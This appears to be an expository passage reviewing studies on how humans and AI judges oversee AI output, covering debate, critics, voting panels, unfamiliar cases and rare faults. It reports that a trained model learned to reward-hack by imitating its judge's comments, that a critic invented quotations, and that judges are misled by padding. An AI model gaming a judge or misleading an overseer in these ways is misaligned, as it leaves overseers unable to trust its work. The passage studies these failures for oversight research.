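Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that people could seldom answer from what they already knew. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, describes the first experiment, in which 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5 Turbo. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time afterward, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the questions that the model got wrong, however, those who had read both sides did clearly better.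 Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

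GPT-4's lists of questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them. In the first wave of participants, the group with lists did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, which offered $15 for each right answer and let people research for longer. The lists failed partly because many of the questions were unhelpful. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

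More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they believed the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so people could still tell them apart to some extent. In the first experiment, the average shift towards the model's answer would move someone from 50% confidence to about 82% if the answer was right, and to about 69% if it was wrong.

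Trusting GPT-4 was a reasonable way to get answers, since accepting all of them would have scored 75%, but a poor way to catch the 12 wrong ones. A separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer did harm, but the results give no sign that it helped.

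Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to these simple forms of help and reveal little about stronger ones. They recommend that future studies compare any new method with simply showing people the model's answer. Neither experiment tested the effect of practice with feedback, so some of the errors could be due to distribution mismatch rather than a capability gap.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

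An overseer who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge pieces of it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5 mini break each question into smaller ones, answer them and give a confidence score for each answer. People answered the smaller questions that scored below 0.8, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

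This raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that require web searches, 18 on very hard academic questions and 25 on questions about long stories. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think the model had divided the conversations by topic, which doesn't help to tell whether a speaker is lying. All these samples were small, because the researchers used only the questions on which the model was least confident, including about 15 academic questions and 30 about stories.

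Splitting answers into parts also did not help in an automated test by Recchia and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke answers into single facts, a program checked each fact by web search, and the model then gave an overall verdict. These verdicts were no better than those from asking a model directly. An answer can contain only true facts and still apply the wrong legal rule, and someone has to know enough to include the choice of rule among the parts to be checked.

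A good split can also help with unfamiliar cases. A judge used to short agent runs may do well on a long one if the run is divided into ten short stretches. The split makes the material familiar without necessarily making the judge more skilled.

### Critiques written by AI

A critic is a model that reads an answer and reports what is wrong with it, so the overseer only has to check the objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this approach on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model answered and defended its answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The study compared this judge with one given only the defence.

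| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. These judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. Because no pair had a better critic without a judge that checked, or the reverse, these five pairs can't show whether either condition would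 be enough alone. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

For human overseers, the form of the help matters as much as its quality. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Giving people just those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

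The researchers then tried ten forms of AI assistance. Showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found let people use the evidence without knowing the AI's verdict. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the 280 hard sentences.

Xu and colleagues later had less success with a wider range of tasks. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions about which the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI got right but by only 5 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from people accepting good suggestions.

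Critics also have blind spots. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared human and AI comments on scientific papers. People made 80% of the comments about a paper's overall merit or novelty, while AI reviewers concentrated on technical faults in claims, experiments and mathematics. On unfamiliar cases, a critique helps only if the critic knows the new kinds of error. A critic trained on the same cases as the judge may miss them too.

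### Debate between two models

A single critic can be wrong or dishonest, and an overseer who lacks skill may not notice. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong models defend opposite answers. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, either in turn or simultaneously, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so the judge only has to settle the point on which the debaters finally disagree.

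One theoretical difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate procedure with a worst-case mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers only "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those where small errors in individual judgments don't overturn the result. It doesn't show how real people respond to skilled rhetoric.

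Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single copy argued for an answer it had been assigned, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

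The debate group's improvement is real, but with only 92 people in that group and 80 in the other, the 9-point difference between their final scores could be chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the weaker models in the study, answered 93% of the same questions correctly without a debate. People who simply accepted its answers would have scored far higher than those who judged debates, although they wouldn't have been overseeing anything.

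Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but still able to evaluate their arguments. They didn't directly vary how much weaker the judge was, so this explanation is tentative.

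Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems using verdicts from a weaker judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that imitated the judge's comments, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. Its rewards went up even though its accuracy went down.

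When the same model also learned to play a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. With an even weaker judge, letting the first player answer the critique helped further. But the critics had to keep to 150 words or fewer. Without this limit, they wrote at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

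The fake judge's comments were a new kind of error that appeared only during training, so a critic that trains alongside the model can help with some unfamiliar cases. But the critic can also learn new ways to mislead the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution.

### Mechanical checks

For some tasks, a procedure can replace the overseer's judgment. To test a program, someone chooses inputs, works out the correct outputs and checks whether the program produces them. For a formal proof, someone writes the claim and each step in a precise language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks whether every step follows from the rules. With either procedure, the overseer doesn't need the skill to find the solution or follow the reasoning.

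Kenton and colleagues compared their judges with a program that checked each final answer against the correct one. Training with this program reached a peak accuracy of 77.3%, and debate closed about 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the program. However, the program needed the correct answer to every problem, and it would have passed a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning.

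Bad work can pass tests that miss the situation in which it fails. Elasky and colleagues used a version of a programming benchmark with rebuilt tests, because too many wrong programs had passed the original ones. Similarly, a valid formal proof doesn't help a user if the formal claim doesn't match what the user wanted to know. Someone still needs the skill to choose the tests or check the claim.

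Where a complete check is impossible, several partial ones can help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's claim only if it passes checks that each have a known maximum rate of letting false claims through. If that maximum is 20% and the checks fail independently, three checks together let through at most 0.8% of false claims (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The paper also counts how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

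Mechanical checks can work well even on work from an unfamiliar system or in an unfamiliar style. A proof checker, for example, applies the same rules to every proof. A fixed set of tests gives less protection, because a new system can fail in situations that nobody thought to test.

### Panels that share a mistake

If one overseer isn't good enough, a team can take a vote among several. This works when they make different mistakes. Suppose each overseer is wrong on 20% of cases, and the errors are independent. With three overseers, the majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

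3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

Now suppose that the overseers share half of their errors. On 10% of cases, they all fall for the same trick, such as a false report that the tests passed. On the other cases, each makes errors independently, just often enough to keep its total error rate at 20%.

| Overseers voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
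| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

More votes remove the slips, but the error rate never falls below 10%, the share of cases that everyone gets wrong. A team can learn from data which overseers are more reliable and give their votes more weight, but this doesn't help on those cases either, because nobody votes correctly.

Real panels of language models share many errors. A common estimate of the number of independent votes in a panel is

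*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Some of those items may have had faulty reference labels, which would also make all nine look wrong together.

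*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it still outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from a different family is more useful than adding another prompt.

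Discussion can make a panel's errors more alike. Carro and colleagues had seven language-model judges discuss each debate before giving a final verdict. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed different models and personas. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be chance. In these panels, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. With human judges, a vote weighted by confidence was right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it, and discussion among the judges did not improve it further.

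Shared help, like discussion, can make people's judgments more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Eight ratings of one paper are weak evidence, but the critique may have brought the four people's opinions closer together. A team that wants independent votes can collect each person's first verdict before showing anyone a critique.

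### Checking that skill has improved

If a remedy has repaired a lack of skill, the overseer should make fewer errors on familiar cases too, since unfamiliarity didn't cause those errors. The team can test this by comparing the overseer's errors with and without the remedy, on both familiar and deployment cases of the same kind.

In the earlier coding example, the judge misjudged 32% of long runs from the old agent and 36% from the new one. Suppose a critic lowers these rates to 20% and 24%. The judge with the critic is then better at judging long runs in general. If the critic instead lowers only the new agent's rate, to 32%, it has done only what practice on the new runs would have done. The team could then compare the price of the critic with that of the practice.

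The familiar cases have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. The same judge got only 7% of short runs wrong, so even a useful critic might have almost no measurable effect there. The team should also check both acceptance rates, in case the critic has only made the judge reject more of everything.

The test is also worth repeating once the overseers have had some practice. Jain and colleagues found that as their human raters became more experienced, even evidence alone stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of assistance began to do harm. Some of the early benefit probably came from making up for a lack of practice, so a team that tested only new raters could adopt assistance that its experienced raters would do better without.

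## Testing whether an overseer is unfamiliar with the cases

A test for unfamiliarity changes only how familiar the overseer is with the cases. It holds constant what the tests for skill vary, such as the time, documents or reference answer the overseer has to work with. A team can give one overseer familiar and new cases that are otherwise matched, compare equally skilled overseers who have worked on different cases, or test one overseer before and after practice.

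The overseer has to stay the same during the test, which is easy to overlook when it is a rented model. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a day when the pass rate on one factual accuracy check at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, fell from 97% to 11%. A supplier had upgraded the language model that did the judging, and MagicSchool's tools had not become less accurate.

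### Telling new from difficult

The main problem with comparing familiar and new cases is that the new ones are often harder. In the earlier coding example, the judge's error rate rose by 18 points, but unfamiliarity caused only 8 of them, and harder work caused the other 10.

If a company has a second overseer that learned the job on the new agent's runs, the company can separate the two causes by having both overseers judge both kinds of run, without waiting for anyone to practise. The figures for the second overseer are also hypothetical.

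| Overseer | Error on old agent's runs | Error on new agent's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on the old agent | 12% | 30% |
| Learned on the new agent | 20% | 22% |

On each kind of run, the overseer familiar with it has an error rate 8 points lower than the other's, so familiarity lowers the error rate by 8 points. The new runs raise the first overseer's error rate by 18 points and the second's by 2. The average increase, 10 points, is due to the new runs being harder.

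The two overseers don't need to be equally skilled. Suppose the second one's extra skill lowers its error rates by 4 points on both kinds of run, to 16% and 18%. The measured advantage of familiarity is then 4 points on the old runs and 12 on the new ones, and the average is still 8. The method fails if the extra skill helps more with one kind of run, which is another reason to assign reviewers at random.

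Testing one overseer before and after practice, as in the four-cell design, is more direct, but it takes time and labelled cases. Many studies instead compare people who already differ in experience, so it matters a great deal how the researchers found them.

### Who can recognise AI-written text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people which of 60 articles a language model had written. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to match their titles and subtitles. The participants received no training or feedback.

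| Annotators | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who seldom or never used language models for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 3% | 0.89 |

The first group did no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the second group.

The written explanations suggest that the frequent users had learned facts about AI prose that even experienced, skilled writers may not know. They knew particular words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The frequent users also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than language models do, and the others assumed the reverse.

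However, the frequent users also worked with words professionally, and Russell and colleagues had selected them for doing well. The study began with five people, one of whom, an editor who used language models every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited ten more frequent users with a background in editing or writing. Each recruit first judged five articles that had fooled at least three of the original five people. Only five recruits got four or more right, and four of those five later judged at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly. These four and the original editor are the "experts" in the table.

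So the 93% describes frequent users who passed a test, and it comes partly from the test itself. Luck doesn't explain much of it, because the same five people caught 94% of the AI articles in a fresh batch written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 10% false alarms. But the study doesn't show that most frequent users can do this. Counting everyone who tried gives a different picture:

| Background | Reached 90% accuracy |
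|---|---|
| Works with words, often uses language models for writing | 5 of 11 |
| Works with words, seldom or never uses them for writing | 0 of 3 |
| Works in finance, uses them daily but not for writing | 0 of 1 |

The five recruits who failed the short trial never saw the full set, so more than 5 of the 11 might have reached 90% if all had seen it. The three people in the second row are the best evidence against general writing skill as the explanation. One was a writer, one did transcription and editing, and one was a tutor, copywriter and author, yet none of them could do the task. But three people is a very small sample, and if exposure made no difference and the five successes were distributed at random among the 15 people, all five would be in the top row about 15% of the time.

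Everyone in the study who wrote or edited with language models also had a job working with words. Exposure to the models may therefore be enough on its own, or it may help only people who already read closely for a living. To find out, researchers could take editors who have never used a language model, have half of them edit AI drafts for a month and the other half human drafts, and then test everyone on the same articles. Adding people from other jobs to both groups would show whether an editor's skill is necessary.

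Experience with some AI text also didn't prepare every expert to recognize a newer model's writing. One expert caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by the newer o1-Pro, after taking its contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The other four each caught at least 90% of o1-Pro's articles.

Russell and colleagues also tried something close to a practice test on AI judges by compiling the experts' clues into a guidebook and giving it to two language models. With the guidebook, GPT-4o caught 80% of the o1-Pro articles, up from 57%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 7%. The share that o1 caught fell from 40% to 13%. The experts had already read these articles when they listed their clues, so the guidebook may have suited this batch better than others. GPT-4o's gain still suggests that part of its error came from not knowing what to look for.

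### Experts near and within their speciality

Exposure can also vary within one person, since a researcher knows some topics better than others. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts judge long, referenced reports that AI systems wrote to answer research questions. In the "near" condition, four computer scientists each chose five existing questions close to their own field. In the "deep" condition, those four and a mathematician each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately, such as their own past research. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports.

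For each question, the experts compared reports by three systems. The table shows how often an expert and the LLM judge agreed on which of two reports was better, or agreed that the reports were tied.

| What they judged | Near speciality | Exact speciality |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
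| Claims with full support from citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Hwang and colleagues emphasise the 11-point rise in agreement on relevance. With 60 comparisons in one condition and 75 in the other, the 95% interval around that difference is about 17 points either way, and wider once we account for several comparisons sharing a question. The 10-point fall in the fourth row is similarly uncertain. These figures alone don't show that closer knowledge of the topic changed the verdicts.

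A follow-up gives clearer evidence. The researchers took the ten questions from each condition on which the expert and the LLM judge had differed most, and showed the expert each of 151 disagreements about relevance, with the judge's reasoning where it existed. The expert could keep the original verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. In both conditions, experts kept their own verdict only 15 to 17% of the time. When they didn't keep it, they switched to the judge's verdict significantly more often if the question was near their speciality than if it was within their exact speciality (p = 0.004), where they more often called the difference subjective.

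The p-value overstates the certainty because it treats the 151 disagreements as independent, although they came from 20 questions and at most five people. The direction is plausible, since someone who half knows a topic has fewer reasons to resist a confident explanation. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people gained confidence in GPT-4's answers after reading them, even when the answers were wrong.

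Nobody checked whether the experts were right to defer to the LLM judge, so we can't say that near-experts made more errors. They may have learned something true from the judge's reasons. The experts in the deep condition had also written the questions, so they knew what they had wanted to find out, which is a different advantage from knowing the field. The researchers could separate these advantages by having each expert also judge questions written by a colleague in the same speciality.

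### AI judges on altered cases

Researchers can run the same AI judge on cases that they vary in many ways. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this with four judges that decide whether a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request is harmful. Earlier tests had found that such judges agree closely with people. The new study varied the chatbot that wrote the reply, the kind of request, and the method of attack used to get the chatbot to comply. People labelled 6,642 replies.

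On average, the judges did only slightly better than random guessing. On a set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, the HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Each combination of chatbot and attack had about 137 replies on average, so a 13-point difference between two combinations is barely more than chance could produce. Even on the 41 out of 100 kinds of request that the judges handled best, their average accuracy was only 70%.

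A judge can fail on new cases because its cut-off is in the wrong place. If it still scores harmful replies higher than harmless ones, moving the cut-off will restore much of its accuracy. The area under the ROC curve measures this as the chance that a random harmful reply gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For JailJudge on Llama's replies, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have worked well.

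These results apply to replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers labelled only those to save labelling costs. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 replies to be harmful. The selection removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the harmless replies that a similar system had wrongly flagged.

This can reconcile the new results with the old ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals and the other 100 look harmful, though only half of them are. A judge that classifies 99% of the refusals and 55% of the others correctly is correct on 94.6% of all replies. It would easily pass an ordinary test, but it would do little better than guessing on the replies that look harmful, which matter most.

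The study therefore shows that the judges fail on these replies, but not how much of the failure is due to unfamiliarity. Measuring that would require either comparing their performance on these replies with their performance on equally ambiguous replies of a kind they had trained on, or training them further on some of the labelled replies and testing them on the rest.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li et al., October 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. Li and colleagues made several versions of each pair of answers, all with the same planted error. In one version, both answers had a more polished style. In another, padding made the wrong answer about twice as long. On pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly on both the plain and polished versions 73.9% of the time, but on both the plain and padded versions only 32.2% of the time. So on roughly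 40% of these pairs, it chose correctly on the plain version but incorrectly on the padded one.

The error was the same in both versions, so Llama can't have lacked the knowledge to recognise it. It may have learned during training that longer answers are usually better, a rule that fails when somebody pads a bad answer. Practice on padded answers with feedback would show whether it can unlearn this.

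Li and colleagues also compared results on JudgeBench, a public test for judges, with results on a version to which other researchers had added features that tend to mislead judges. Averaged over three measures, scores on the altered version were lower by 47 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 25 for Llama and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haiku had scored higher than Llama on all three measures of the ordinary test. Its higher starting scores explain part of its larger loss, but a team that chose Haiku for those scores would have benefited little from them on the altered pairs.

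How researchers select test items can also affect the comparison. Haiku's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 in spotting missing qualifications, mentioned earlier, came from items that at least one of the judges had got wrong. On 30 items built without looking at the judges' errors, Haiku scored 33% and Sonnet 37%, which is no real difference.

### When the new cases are also harder

Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write its own versions of some of the flawed answers that GPT-4o had written for the main test. Judges scored up to 40 points lower on Claude's versions, although the errors had matching subtlety ratings. It is more likely that Claude's errors were harder to spot in ways the ratings missed than that the judges were unfamiliar with a new author. The judges' ranking hardly changed on four of the five measures that the researchers could compare, and GPT-4o, which was also a judge,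 had ranked only sixth of seven on the answers it wrote itself.

Computer vision researchers had the same problem several years earlier. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used since 2009 to test image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original.

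Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, then tested people. Many photographs show several objects, so the researchers first spent months working out every acceptable label for each image. Five of them practised on 3,000 of the original images, with immediate feedback in some exercises, and then labelled 1,000 other original images and 1,000 new ones in random order.

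| Labeller | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion extra images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The other two people also changed by less than a point, while every classifier lost 5 to 8 points. Three of the five people had seen the test images at least six months earlier, but D and E had never seen them and did just as well. FixRes was better than person A on the original images but no better on the new ones, so a test on the original images alone would have wrongly ranked FixRes above person A for use on new images.

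People had also practised only on the original images, so their results suggest that the new images weren't much harder, at least for people. That would mean the classifiers lost accuracy because the new images were unfamiliar. Other researchers give two reasons to think that this overstates the effect of unfamiliarity.

One is the reference standard, which accepted only one label per image. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the original drop to the fact that a larger share of the new images had several valid labels. Shankar and colleagues had already allowed for this, which may be one reason their classifiers lost less than the 11 to 14 points in the first study.

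The other is a flaw in how researchers matched the images. To make the new set as easy as the old one, they asked about ten online workers per image whether the label was right, then chose new images with the same approval rates as the old. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flipping coins. If someone flips each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, the kept coins will have the same record as two-headed coins, but they will land tails half the time from then on. In the same way, some of the new images got high approval by luck and were harder than the old images they matched.

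A simple model from the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in the pool of candidate images, the true approval rate follows a beta distribution, a common curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β, and that in the old set it follows one with parameters α + 1 and β. If *n* workers rate each image, the new set is a mixture of

A fraction *n* / (*n* + α + β) of the images are like the old set, and the other (α + β) / (*n* + α + β) are like the unselected pool.

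With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set is no easier than the unselected pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image and found an average approval rate of 85% for the old images and 81% for the new. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained. Most of the drop that looked like unfamiliarity therefore came from the new images being harder. Their method still used one label per image, so their correction may partly overlap with that of Shankar and colleagues, and subtracting both could remove some of the drop twice.

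The same problem arises when a team matches an agent's new runs to its old ones using one reviewer's difficulty ratings. If the new runs are harder in general, more of those rated "easy" will have got that rating by chance than among the old runs rated "easy". Collecting several ratings per run reduces the problem, and so does rating the chosen runs again afterwards, because the chance errors that got them chosen don't carry over to the second ratings.

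### When bad work becomes rare

An overseer's flags can also become much less reliable when bad outputs become rarer, even if the overseer's skill and familiarity don't change. The table shows this effect among 10,000 outputs, assuming the overseer flags 95% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones.

| Bad outputs | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
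| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The overseer's accuracy is 95% in every row, and its Youden index is 0.90. Only the precision, the share of flags that are correct, has changed. If *p* is the share of bad outputs, *D* the share of those that the overseer flags and *F* the share of good outputs that it flags,

precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

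When *p* is small, precision depends mostly on *p* and on the ratio of *D* to *F*. Catching 99% of bad outputs instead of 95% hardly improves precision, but reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.5% raises it from 16% to 66% in the 1% row.

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows this with tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If about 2% of references are invented, only one in every 6 to 10 references that the best tools flag is actually invented. For the most aggressive tools, it is fewer than one in 35, though they catch at least 87% of the invented references. By the formula, those tools must also flag at least 60% of genuine references.

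A team may test its overseer on equal numbers of good and bad outputs, then find that most of the overseer's flags in deployment are false. Before paying for practice, the team can check whether unfamiliarity is the cause by labeling a random sample of deployment outputs, including ones without flags, and comparing *D* and *F* with their values in the test. If neither has changed, unfamiliarity isn't the cause.

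MagicSchool had this problem with its 21 automatic judges, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as flattery or a wrong fact. In six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks, and a second language model did not confirm 94% of those failures. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. Precision was this low even though false flags made up less than 8% of the roughly 52,000 verdicts, because real faults were so rare.

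Rohlfs and colleagues then had most of the judges examine each case up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every verdict was a fail. They also chose the best language model for each judge and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear and serious faults would count. The judge that looked for shallow answers went from flagging 55% of the cases to flagging 0.1%. Together, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose to 49%. The judges also caught all 570 examples in a separate set of obvious, severe faults, including some they had missed before.

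The improvement is probably real but smaller in practice than the measured one. The team adjusted the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them. It also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. Since the severe faults were deliberately obvious, nobody knows how many moderate ones the stricter judges miss. Because the team made all three changes together, the results don't show which helped most.

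A further complication is that rarity can change human overseers' error rates. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, describes the classic effect. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, usually raise fewer false alarms, and give up searching sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

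Levari and colleagues found the opposite, that people widen a category as its members become rare. A reviewer looking for rude replies might start flagging curt ones once the chatbot has stopped being rude. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (blast cells are immature blood cells that can indicate leukaemia) discusses both effects. It cites evidence that feedback after each case can determine which effect occurs when people don't know in advance how common the target is.

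Either effect can look like unfamiliarity when a reviewer moves from a balanced test to real work. A change in strictness moves both rates in the same direction, so the reviewer either catches fewer faults and raises fewer false alarms, or does more of both. If the reviewer catches fewer faults but raises more false alarms, a change in strictness can't explain it, and the cases are probably unfamiliar or harder. The surest check is to test reviewers at the rate of bad work they will meet on the job, but this takes many cases when bad work is rare. In breast screening, where cancer may be present in 0.5% of images, a test needs 4,000 images to include 20 with cancer.

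## Remedies for unfamiliarity with the cases

A team whose overseer is unfamiliar with the cases can try to improve the individual verdicts or just correct their average. The team needs better verdicts to decide which of an agent's runs to reject. If it only wants to know what share of the runs succeeded, a corrected average may be enough.

### Practice with feedback

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts each and asked them which text in each pair was written by a person and which by GPT-4o. Participants were randomly assigned to learn the right answer after every pair or to get their results only at the end. Those with feedback after every pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it.

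The 65.1% includes the early pairs, before anyone had learned much. A rough calculation from the reported trend puts the feedback group at about 55% on the first pair and 75% on the last, though the results fluctuate from pair to pair. The group without feedback didn't improve measurably, so seeing more texts was not enough on its own.

Participants seem to have started with a misleading rule, that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when they found the human text easier to read. With feedback the ratio was 3.4, so people relied on the rule less. Without feedback, people were right less than half the time when they felt most certain, and several were wrong on most pairs. Both problems largely disappeared with feedback. Practice is a promising remedy for wrong rules of this kind, because people can drop them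 quickly.

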